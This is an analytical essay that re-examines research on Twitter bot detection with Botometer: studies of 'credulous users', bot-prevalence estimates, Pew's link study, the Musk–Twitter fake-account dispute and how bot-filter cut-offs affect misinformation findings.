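The credulous label divides people into two groups, so someone just above the cut-off counts the same as someone who follows far more bots. In *How many bots are you following?*, Balestrucci instead tried to predict the share of bots among the accounts a person follows. The study used the same 2,838 people and the same inputs: the ClassA- profile features, Botometer+ (mainly Botometer's scores), and the two together.

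### Small gains over guessing the average

Balestrucci judged the predictions mainly by their mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the predicted share and the actual one. For example, if three people have bot-friend shares of 2%, 6% and 16%, and a model predicts 5%, 7% and 10%, its errors are 3, 1 and 6 percentage points, so its MAE is 3.3 points. Whether that is good depends on how it compares with a guess made without a model. Guessing the average share, 8%, for each person would give an MAE of 5.3 points.

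The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large misses count for more. It also shows what share of the variance a model explains, or roughly how much of the variation between people it accounts for:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \left(\frac{RMSE_{model}}{RMSE_{baseline}}\right)^2$$

In the example, the RMSE is 3.9 for the model and 5.9 for the constant guess, so the model explains 56% of the variance.

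Balestrucci tried thirteen learning algorithms and compared them with a baseline that always predicts the average. The table gives the lowest errors for each set of features, in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the published errors.

| Features | Lowest MAE | Reduction in MAE | Lowest RMSE | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the average) | 4.21 | | 6.25 | |
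| ClassA- | 3.84 | 9% | 6.02 | 7% |
| Botometer+ | 3.67 | 13% | 5.77 | 15% |
| Both | 3.62 | 14% | 5.72 | 16% |

For a person with 400 friends, guessing the average share of bots would be off by about 17 accounts, and the best model would be off by 14 to 15. Even with all the features, about 84% of the variance remains unexplained, so the predictions would be a poor basis for singling anyone out. Balestrucci nevertheless calls the results promising and suggests using such predictions to identify likely targets of misinformation campaigns in advance.

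The 14% reduction in MAE may also overstate the improvement, because it is relative to guessing the average, and the constant guess with the lowest MAE is the median. In the example, always guessing the median of 6% gives an MAE of 4.7 points instead of 5.3, without any information about the individuals. Bot-friend shares can't fall below zero and a few people probably have very high ones, so the median is likely to be below the average. The algorithm with the lowest MAE, a support vector machine adapted to predict numbers, tends towards the median. Its RMSE was 5.96, so it explained only 9% of the variance. Part of its advantage in MAE may therefore come from predicting closer to the median and not from the features.

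### A class that is easy to find and a share that is hard to predict

The same ClassA- features that identified credulous users with 93% accuracy strangely explain only 7% of the variance in the share of bots a person follows, which the "credulous" label is supposed to reflect. Botometer+ predicts this share better than ClassA- does, although it was much worse at finding credulous users.

Both results could be correct if the label is only weakly related to the bot-friend share. When a fraction $p$ of people have a label, and their average share is $d$ points higher than everyone else's, the label explains $p(1-p)d^2$ of the variance. The total variance is 6.25², or about 39, and 7% of that is 2.8. Credulous users were 11% of the sample, so a gap of between five and six points would account for the whole 7%. The share also varies slightly more among the 316 credulous users (baseline RMSE 6.73)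 than in the full group. A classifier could therefore identify credulous users almost perfectly and still leave most of the variation in bot-friend share unexplained.

A gap this small is surprising, though, because one of the four ranking rules admitted only the 753 people with the highest bot-friend shares. If the shares followed a bell curve, 316 people drawn at random from those 753 would average almost nine points more than everybody else. The other rules may have narrowed the gap by removing people who had very high shares but few friends. That probably explains part of why the gap is so small, but the effect would have to be large to explain all of it.

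The overlap between the ranking rules and ClassA- would help explain why the feature sets swap ranks, since Botometer+ reflects the number of friends and the account's age only indirectly, through Botometer's scores. But the overlap does not explain the importance of followers.

Another possibility is that the high accuracy is partly an artefact of how the datasets were assembled. *Credulous Users and Fake News* (Balestrucci and De Nicola, 2020) lists the best classifier for each of the eight balanced datasets on which the group had trained its credulous classifiers. Their accuracy ranges from 90.35% to 98.26%. All eight datasets contain the same 316 credulous users, and the other users were supposedly assigned at random, so chance should typically move the accuracy by only about one point. A spread of eight points suggests that the groups of other users differed systematically, perhaps because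 they kept some of the order of the three original collections. A classifier that partly detected which collection an account came from could predict the label well and the share badly. But accuracy was still 90% on the hardest dataset, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation either.

Comparing the average bot-friend share of the 316 with that of the other 2,522 would be the quickest way to check how closely the label is related to following bots. Until then, the regression is the better guide to what can be inferred from a profile, because it predicts the share itself, which doesn't depend on the ranking rules or a cut-off.

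Botometer+ may predict the share of bots a person follows better than ClassA- because of errors in how those friends were labelled. People tend to follow accounts like their own, so someone who tweets in Italian probably has many friends who do too. Botometer is less accurate in languages other than English, and Balestrucci's detector relied partly on Botometer's scores to label the friends. A person's own scores may therefore predict how often the detector mislabels that person's friends. Nobody has tested this, but a comparison within a single language would be a start.

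### Retweets of bots and replies to them

Because a person may follow a bot without paying attention to it, Balestrucci and colleagues looked at what the 2,838 people retweeted and replied to. They traced each retweet or reply to the account that posted the original tweet and ran their bot detector on those accounts. The detector labelled about 104,000 of the 1.22 million accounts (8.5%) as bots.

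For the main comparison, they used all 316 credulous users and 316 of the others. They chose the second group by drawing 20 random samples and keeping the one whose average and spread were closest to those of the full group.

| | Credulous users | Comparison sample | Difference | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retweets that came from bots | 16.45% | 13.21% | 3.24 points | 0.27 |
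| Replies that went to bots | 13.77% | 10.81% | 2.96 points | 0.20 |

The standardised difference is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. For retweets, the standard deviations were 11.84 and 12.10 points, so the standardised difference is 3.24 / 11.97 = 0.27. For replies, they were 15.10 and 14.03, so it is 2.96 / 14.57 = 0.20. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Balestrucci's thesis gives slightly different averages for the comparison sample, which raise the standardised difference for replies to 0.26 but don't change the one for retweets.

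The article emphasises the p-values, which were about 0.0005 for retweets and 0.0004 for replies. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. Such low values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that the difference is large. With 316 people in each group, a standardised difference of only 0.16 would give a p-value below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

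The study's rank test gives a better idea of the size of the difference. Its result implies that if one credulous user and one person from the comparison sample were picked at random, the credulous user would have the higher rate of retweeting bots about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. 44% of credulous users and 30% of the others were above the cut-off that best separated the groups.

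### More bots in the feed

Balestrucci and colleagues conclude that credulous users amplify bots' content more than other people do. A simpler explanation is that credulous users see more of it. Suppose everybody retweets a random selection of their friends' posts, and bots post as often as people do. Someone with 15% bots among their friends will then take 15% of their retweets from bots, and someone with 10% will take 10%, even though the two are equally sceptical.

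On this account, a gap of five or six points in bot-friend share would produce a similar gap in retweets, but the observed gap in retweets is about three points. Credulous users might therefore be no more likely than others to retweet a given bot post, and possibly less likely, although people also retweet accounts they don't follow. To test whether credulous users are more gullible, a researcher would have to compare people with the same bot-friend share, or divide the number of bot posts each person retweeted by the number that appeared in their feed. The group had already collected the friends' tweets, so it could have run a rough version of this test.

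Detector errors could produce the same pattern without any bots. The group ran a bot detector on the accounts people followed and on the accounts they retweeted, and these overlap. If the detector mistakes a local theatre for a bot, someone who follows the theatre and retweets its programme will seem to follow a bot and spread its content. The checks on accounts with known owners showed that detectors often misjudge organisations in this way.

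A reply is harder to interpret than a retweet because it may be an objection or a joke. The study counted all replies to bots equally, regardless of content.

### What credulous users do with their tweets

Balestrucci and colleagues also worked out how each group divided its activity between original tweets, retweets and replies.

| | Original tweets | Retweets | Replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
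| Credulous users | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| All the others | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| Comparison sample of the others | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

The three shares should add up to about 1, but in the last row they don't. The sample's share of original tweets is also far below the 0.46 for the group it came from, and with 316 people, chance would normally move the average by only one or two hundredths. The more precise figures in the article suggest a copying error, because the sample's average and standard deviation are almost the same for original tweets (31.13% and 24.85%) as for retweets (0.311 and 0.2485). The true share of original tweets is probably about a half. The article treats the sample's "even lower average" as a finding, but the comparison with all the others is the one to use.

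That comparison gives a standardised difference of 0.38, larger than either difference in contact with bots. The clearest behavioural difference between the groups is therefore that credulous users write more of their own tweets. They also retweet and reply less, which matters for the claim about amplification.

The published percentages of bot content are shares of each person's retweets or replies, not of all their tweets. In 100 tweets, a typical credulous user posts about 29 retweets, 4.7 of them from bots, and 14 replies, 1.9 of them to bots. Other users post about 4.2 retweets from bots and 2.1 replies to bots. The two groups therefore retweet or reply to bots at almost the same rate, about 6.7 and 6.3 times in 100 tweets respectively. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying averages.

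Balestrucci's thesis adds two checks. One concerns quote tweets, in which a user retweets a post with a comment. Bots wrote 18.8% of the posts credulous users quoted and 13.66% of those the comparison sample quoted, but many people had never quoted anything, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The other check widens the credulous group from 316 people to 443 and then 502. Balestrucci writes that the gap between the groups shrank, as it should if the wider groups included people who were not really credulous, and that a growing gap would have cast doubt on the method. The gap in replies shrank from 3.5 points to 2.9 and then 1.6, but the gap in retweets grew from 3.0 points to 4.1 before falling to 2.3. The comparison sample changed each time, and chance alone could move the gap by about a point, so this check neither supports nor refutes the method.

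### Credulous users and false stories

A person who retweets many bots may not be spreading anything false, since bots also post weather reports and museum pictures. Balestrucci and De Nicola therefore started with FakeNewsNet, a public collection of political stories fact-checked by PolitiFact and celebrity gossip fact-checked by GossipCop, with the IDs of tweets that shared each story.

About 1.73 million of the tweets were still available, from 536,513 accounts. The researchers removed 56,548 likely bots with their bot detector. They then used eight classifiers, each trained on one of the balanced datasets, to sort the remaining 479,569 accounts into credulous users and others. They assigned each account to the classifier whose training data it most resembled.

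The classifiers labelled 73% of the human accounts as credulous, compared with 11% of the people in the original sample. These credulous users posted 69% of the humans' tweets that shared false political stories and 61% of those that shared false gossip. Balestrucci and De Nicola take this as evidence that credulous users are strongly involved in spreading fake news. But credulous users would be expected to post about 73% of these tweets even if the label had nothing to do with false stories.

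The published counts allow fairer comparisons.

| | Credulous users | Other humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Political stories** | | |
| Accounts | 185,196 | 71,365 |
| Accounts that shared a false story | 29.6% | 27.4% |
| Tweets of false stories per account | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| False stories as a share of tweets | 29.9% | 24.5% |
| **Gossip** | | |
| Accounts | 178,715 | 68,398 |
| Accounts that shared a false story | 82.3% | 82.5% |
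| Tweets of false stories per account | 1.37 | 2.30 |
| False stories as a share of tweets | 53.9% | 57.5% |

On both topics, credulous users posted fewer false stories per account than other people. The difference for gossip is large, but a few extremely active accounts may explain it. The share of accounts that posted at least one false story is less sensitive to such accounts, and it is almost the same in both groups.

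The best evidence for the researchers' view is that false stories made up a larger share of credulous users' political tweets than of other users'. The researchers themselves make a similar comparison, between the tweets about false political stories and an equally large random set about true ones. Credulous users posted more of the false set than of the true set, and other users did the reverse. For gossip, however, false stories made up a smaller share of credulous users' tweets than of other users', whereas a general tendency to believe false stories should appear on both topics. The researchers also count a tweet as spreading a false story even if its author was making fun of the story.

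In the thesis, Balestrucci considers the extreme case of suspending every credulous user, which would remove between 61% and 70% of the false stories that humans had posted. It would also mean suspending nearly three quarters of the human users and removing 63% of all humans' tweets about true political stories.

The milder proposal in both works is to concentrate fact-checking on credulous users, so that checkers have less to read. This would not have helped in this collection, because credulous users posted 63% of all the humans' tweets and 63% of the ones that shared false stories. Fact-checkers would have found about as many by choosing the same number of the humans' tweets at random.

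## Bot scores as measurements in social research

Most researchers who used Botometer wanted to estimate how many accounts were bots, remove bots from their data so that they could study people, or find out whether bots behaved differently from people. Botometer's errors distort the results differently in each case.

### How many active accounts are bots

The best-known estimate, that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts are bots, comes from Varol and colleagues. They scored their 14 million English-language accounts and counted those above the cut-off that classified the most labelled accounts correctly. The detector trained only on the old honeypot bots gave 9%, and detectors trained on the volunteers' labels gave up to 15%. The range therefore reflects the choice of training data and isn't a margin of error.

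A margin of error would be wider. The honeypot detector's overall accuracy of 86% means that it mislabelled 14% of accounts, more than the 9% it counted as bots. A count can still be right if the errors cancel out:

$$\text{real share} = \text{flagged share} - \text{mislabelled humans} + \text{missed bots}$$

All of these are percentages of the whole population. If every flagged account were human, the mislabelled humans would make up 9% and the missed bots the other 5% of the errors, so the real share would be 9 − 9 + 5 = 5%. If every flagged account were a bot, the real share would be 9 + 14 = 23%. The published accuracy is compatible with anything in between. (This assumes that the volunteers' labels were correct and that the accuracy and the estimate used about the same cut-off.)

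The cut-off probably made the estimates too high. The researchers chose it using labelled accounts that included a far higher proportion of bots than Twitter does. Where bots are rare, there are more humans to mislabel, so the most accurate cut-off is higher. However, Varol and colleagues note that some sophisticated bots may have fooled the volunteers, which would make even 15% too low.

The estimate also covers only accounts that tweeted about once a day or more, so it leaves out people who mainly read and most fake followers. Twitter's own 2014 estimate, which Varol and colleagues cite, was 5% to 8.5% of its user base, which is a different population.

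Some researchers checked their bot labels much less thoroughly. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), a survey of published estimates, quotes researchers who looked up only the top 15 bots they had found. Four of the accounts no longer existed, Twitter had suspended seven and quarantined two, and the researchers counted all 13 as correctly labeled. But Twitter also suspends people, and people delete their own accounts, so these outcomes don't prove that the accounts were bots.

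### Who posts the links

Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018) estimated the share of links that bots post. In the summer of 2017, Pew collected about 1.16 million tweets that linked to 2,315 popular websites, from 140,545 accounts with English-language profiles. It counted every account with a score of at least 0.43 as a bot and concluded that bots had posted 66% of the links.

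The researchers tested this cut-off more carefully than most. They labelled 100 random accounts by hand and found that 0.37 worked best. On 206 accounts that two other groups had labelled, the best cut-off was 0.42, with an accuracy of about 78%. They chose 0.43 because Botometer's developers had found it suited newer bots.

At a cut-off of 0.37, the detector had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.86 on the 100 accounts, so it flagged about 105 accounts (0.86 / 0.82 × 100) for every 100 real bots. Nearly a fifth of the accounts it flagged were not bots, but it missed almost as many real bots, so the total was about right. This is encouraging, although the sample is small and the researchers chose the cut-off using the same 100 accounts.

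The headline figure, however, is a share of links, so a very active account counts for more than a quiet one. Twitter later suspended 5,592 of the likely bots and 1,634 of the other accounts. Pew reports that the likely bots were suspended at 4.6 times the rate of the others. Together, these figures imply that there were about 60,000 likely bots, or 43% of all the accounts. They posted roughly 13 of the collected tweets each, compared with five for everyone else. Pew's accuracy tests weighted every account equally, so they don't show how many of the links came from mislabelled people. Unusually active people are among those Botometer tends to mislabel.

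Some critics gave individual examples. Engadget's *Study says Twitter bots share 66 percent of links to popular websites* (2018) mentions Rob Pegoraro, a journalist who wrote all his own tweets and had a score of 37%. He counted as human in the study, but his score was right at the cut-off that had worked best on Pew's own sample. Aaron Smith, Pew's director of research, replied in a comment quoted by Silicon Republic that an opinion poll may include a few people with very unusual views and still describe the public accurately. The comparison works well for random errors, but not if a detector repeatedly makes the same mistake about the same kind of person.

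Pew also compared news sites by the politics of their audiences. According to a press release on YubaNet, likely bots posted 57% to 66% of the links to sites with mixed or centrist audiences and a smaller share of the links to strongly liberal or conservative sites. If Botometer had mistaken many political enthusiasts for bots, the partisan sites should have had the higher shares. This makes the comparison harder to dismiss than the 66% figure, but it doesn't show whether the links were to anything false.

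### Elon Musk's case against Twitter

In April 2022 Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion. In July he tried to withdraw, arguing in part that Twitter had understated its number of fake accounts. *Twitter v. Musk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) reproduces his allegations with the company's answer to each.

Twitter had estimated that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users", the accounts that log in on a given day through a service that can show advertisements. Its reviewers checked about 100 of these accounts a day, or 9,000 a quarter, using private as well as public data. A random sample of 9,000 accounts is large enough for this estimate, though Musk called it meagre. If the reviewers labelled 5% of the accounts as fake, the margin of sampling error would be about half a percentage point. Wrong labels are a more serious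 concern, and a larger sample wouldn't correct them.

Musk's experts used Botometer on accounts that had publicly tweeted or liked something in the first week of July, and classed 33% of them as false or spam. Only about 30% of Twitter's daily users were visible this way. The experts assumed the rest were genuine and multiplied 0.33 by 0.30 to get a minimum of 10% of daily users, or more than 20 million accounts.

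The assumption about the invisible accounts favours Twitter, but the 10% is a minimum only if the 33% is right. If Twitter's 5% were correct and every fake account were visible, about 17% of the visible accounts would be fake. A detector that caught 90% of those fakes and mislabelled 22% of the genuine accounts would still flag 33% of the visible accounts. In Gallwitz and Kreil's tests, Botometer mislabelled between 10% and 36% of the people in most groups, so an error rate of 22% is quite possible.

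Twitter objected that the experts' data included accounts outside its count of daily users, and that Botometer looks for automation, which Twitter often allows. For example, an account that automatically reports earthquakes is a bot but isn't spam. The company also cited a press report from May that Botometer had given Musk's account a score of 4 out of 5.

The filing did not give the cut-off. Kaicheng Yang, who maintained Botometer, told reporters that the 33% "doesn't mean anything" without one, as Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour* recounts. He told The Independent that lowering the cut-off from three to two on the five-point scale would classify more accounts as bots. He also told the news site KVIA that data on accounts that tweet leaves out bots that only follow people. Musk's method could therefore miss fake accounts as well as overcount them.

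Botometer's developers had warned against this kind of estimate before the filing. In Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (May 2022), they described accounts that mix bot and human behaviour, which makes any single percentage hard to defend. Musk completed the purchase that October without a trial, so no court ruled on the figure.

### Removing bots before studying people

Researchers who remove likely bots need the remaining accounts to represent people fairly, but they don't need an exact count of bots. At the error rates Varol and colleagues measured, filtering 1,000 accounts, 150 of them bots, would leave 722 humans and only 16 bots. The sample could still be biased if the 128 humans removed differ from the 722 who remain, for example by tweeting more or having joined more recently.

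The most prominent study to filter bots is *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). It traced about 126,000 cascades, each a tweet and all its retweets, for 2,448 rumours that fact-checkers had investigated. False rumours spread faster and reached more people than true ones. Vosoughi and colleagues attributed the difference to people, because bots seemed to help true and false rumours equally.

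Before the analysis, they removed every account with a Botometer score of at least 0.5, which was 13.2% of the total. They then repeated the work with the bots included, with lower cut-offs, and with a second detector based on features from a study of spammers by Almaatouq and colleagues. They also tried removing every cascade that a bot had started. The table shows how often a tweet got at least one retweet, calculated from their published counts, and how much each filter reduced the average size of the cascades. (The researchers averaged the logarithms of the sizes, so that a few huge cascades wouldn't dominate.)

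| What the researchers removed | Share of accounts removed | False: retweeted at least once | True: retweeted at least once | Fall in average size, false | Fall in average size, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 48% | 32% | | |
| Scores of 0.5 or more | 13% | 39% | 25% | 26% | 24% |
| The same, plus cascades that bots started | Not given | 32% | 21% | 43% | 40% |
| Scores of 0.4 or more | 27% | 26% | 21% | 58% | 44% |
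| Scores of 0.3 or more | 54% | 26% | 19% | 67% | 52% |
| Bots found by the second detector | 11% | 37% | 21% | 30% | 37% |

False rumours did better than true ones with every filter, so the direction of the main finding doesn't depend on Botometer, but the size of the advantage does. The gap in average cascade size was about 70% smaller with a cut-off of 0.4 than with 0.5, and more than 80% smaller with 0.3.

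Vosoughi and colleagues write that all their findings still hold at the lower cut-offs. Their tests give p-values near zero but appear to treat every cascade as independent, although many cascades concern the same rumour. They also report standard errors that allow for this. The gap in average size is 2.4 of these standard errors at a cut-off of 0.5, which chance is unlikely to explain, but only 1.4 at 0.4 and 0.9 at 0.3. The evidence on depth, the number of steps in the longest retweet chain, is slightly stronger, with a gap of about two standard errors at 0.4.

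The results for the cut-off of 0.3 are also inconsistent. The study measures the difference between false and true cascades by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The shares of false and true cascades with at least one retweet differ by 6.3 percentage points in the published counts, so the largest gap must be at least that big. The study reports gaps of 2.1 points for size and 2.3 for depth, so either the counts or these gaps must be wrong.

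The claim that bots helped true and false rumours equally is less secure than the main finding. It holds at the cut-off of 0.5, where removing bots reduced the spread of the two kinds of rumour by 26% and 24%. At the lower cut-offs, the filter removed more of the spread of false rumours, and the second detector removed more of the spread of true ones. A study that used a cut-off of 0.4 might have concluded that bots favour false news.

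Vosoughi and colleagues found that people who spread false rumours had fewer followers, tweeted less and had joined Twitter more recently than those who spread true ones. At least some versions of Botometer have given falsely high scores to new and inactive accounts, so a low cut-off may have removed more real people from the false cascades than from the true ones. This would have narrowed the gap between false and true rumours even if bots played no part.

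Later work reinterpreted the finding for reasons unrelated to bots. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) compares true and false cascades of equal size. The results suggest that true and false news spread in much the same way, and that the main difference is that false news is more infectious. False cascades would then be deeper and broader because they are larger.

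Measuring depth also involves guesswork, because Twitter's data link every retweet to the original tweet. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore used the timing of retweets and lists of followers to infer who had retweeted whom. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) tests such assumptions, partly on more than 40,000 true and false stories from Twitter. Reconstructing the chains greatly changed which users appeared influential.

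### Comparing likely bots with other accounts

Researchers often compare the share of likely bots in two groups. If the detector has the same recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$ in both, then

$$q_1 - q_2 = (r - f)(p_1 - p_2)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the real shares of bots and $q_1$ and $q_2$ the shares that the detector flags. With a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10, a real difference of ten percentage points shows up as seven. Errors of this kind make a difference look smaller but don't create one.

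Unequal error rates can make bots seem more common in one group than in another when they are not. Suppose that bots make up 10% of both groups and that the detector catches 80% of them, but mislabels 5% of the humans in the first group and 15% in the second. It flags 12.5% of the first group and 21.5% of the second. No cut-off is sure to fix this, because the humans in the second group may look more like bots.

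Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, made such a comparison around the 2016 US election. From May 2016 to March 2017, they collected 13.6 million tweets that linked to articles from 120 websites with a reputation for false or misleading stories. The team used a cut-off of 0.5, and three of its six members had helped to build Botometer.

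In a random sample of accounts that had posted at least one such link, likely bots were few but very active.

| | All 915 accounts | The 54 likely bots | Likely bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 915 | 54 | 6% |
| Tweets linking to low-credibility articles | 11,656 | 3,587 | 31% |
| Different low-credibility articles | 7,726 | 2,608 | 34% |
| Tweets linking to fact-checks | 598 | 4 | 0.7% |

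The likely bots averaged 66 tweets with such links, compared with nine for the other accounts. But the 31% comes from only 54 accounts, so a few extremely active ones could change it considerably. The sample originally had 1,000 accounts, but 85 had disappeared or become private before the researchers could score them.

The researchers then scored 961 of the 1,000 accounts that had posted the most links to these sites, and labelled 33% as bots. They considered whether Botometer might give higher scores to accounts because they were active, and rejected this because scores and activity were not correlated overall. The lack of correlation helps, but it doesn't rule out mistakes about people who post political links all day, like the hyperactive users whom Botometer flagged in the debate over masks. Inspecting the 320 or so flagged accounts by hand would have been a more direct test.

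Shao and colleagues also found that likely humans retweeted these articles from likely bots as readily as from one another, and concluded that people can't tell bots from humans. But if many of the likely bots were in fact people, others would retweet them like people. Detector errors make the two groups look more alike, so they could have produced this result.

The researchers also found that likely bots were especially common among the accounts that shared an article in the first few seconds after it appeared on Twitter. They suggest that this early activity helps articles go viral. But some of these accounts may have been the websites' own automatic feeds, which would be the first to post any article, whether or not it became popular.

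To measure the bots' importance, the researchers removed accounts from the retweet network one at a time and counted how many articles and retweets remained. Removing the most retweeted accounts, which were unlikely to be bots, had the largest effect. Removing accounts with high bot scores was the second-best way to reduce the number of articles. The analysis credits every retweet to the original poster, so the ranking could change if it used the actual chains of retweets.

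### Different cut-offs in an election study

Shao and colleagues report that they reached the same conclusions with other cut-offs. The clearest example is their test of whether bots targeted swing states before the election. They took likely bots that listed a US state as their location and compared each state's bot activity with its expected margin of victory.

| Cut-off | Tweets by likely bots, August to October 2016 | Correlation with expected margin |
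|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,135,816 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 793,909 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 588,751 | 0.30 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 nearly halves the number of tweets by likely bots but barely affects the correlation. The correlation is positive, which means that bots claimed to be in safe states more often than in close ones, so the researchers found no sign of targeting. But if Botometer mislabelled more people in some states than in others, all three correlations could be wrong in the same way, and changing the cut-off wouldn't reveal the error.

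Shao and colleagues argue that their results don't contradict those of Vosoughi and colleagues, who played down the role of bots. Vosoughi and colleagues studied individual stories that fact-checkers had investigated, while Shao and colleagues studied everything from certain websites. The two studies also answer different questions, since bots could post a large share of low-credibility links without explaining why false rumours spread further than true ones.

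Both studies used a cut-off of 0.5, but the two cut-offs may not be equivalent. Shao and colleagues rescaled Botometer's scores before applying the cut-off, and Vosoughi and colleagues don't mention doing so. This may partly explain why one study flagged 6% of accounts and the other 13%.

### Trolls and coordinated campaigns

In these studies, a "human" is any account that scores below the cut-off, including accounts run by people paid to deceive. A Russian troll persona such as @jenn_abrams could easily have passed the filter that Vosoughi and colleagues used. Their finding that humans were responsible for the spread of false news therefore doesn't separate ordinary users from professional trolls.

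Bot scores are better suited to finding the automated accounts that such operations use to amplify their messages, and are a poor way to find the whole campaign. In the 2019 UK election, scores were almost unrelated to coordination, so selecting high-scoring accounts would have missed many coordinated accounts and included many that were acting alone.

State-run accounts are also hard to score retrospectively, because researchers often learned who ran them only when Twitter removed them and published their tweets. By then Botometer could no longer look them up. A removed account has no score in a study, which is different from having a low score. In Shao and colleagues' sample, the 85 accounts without scores outnumbered the 54 likely bots.

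### Research since the loss of new scores

Some researchers now rely on stored scores, as in *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication*. Because accounts change, an old score can reflect what an account was like when it posted an old tweet better than a new score would. But researchers can't recalculate the old score with another version of Botometer unless they also kept the account's data.

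Researchers with stored scores can still vary the cut-off, as in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, and can label some of the accounts by hand from archived tweets.

Some researchers have turned to other platforms for new data. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* uses posts from Bluesky, a smaller network similar to Twitter, alongside its Twitter data. Botometer's scores don't apply to such a network, because its developers trained it on Twitter accounts. To filter out bots there, researchers need either a new detector and newly labelled accounts, or a method that detects groups of accounts acting together.
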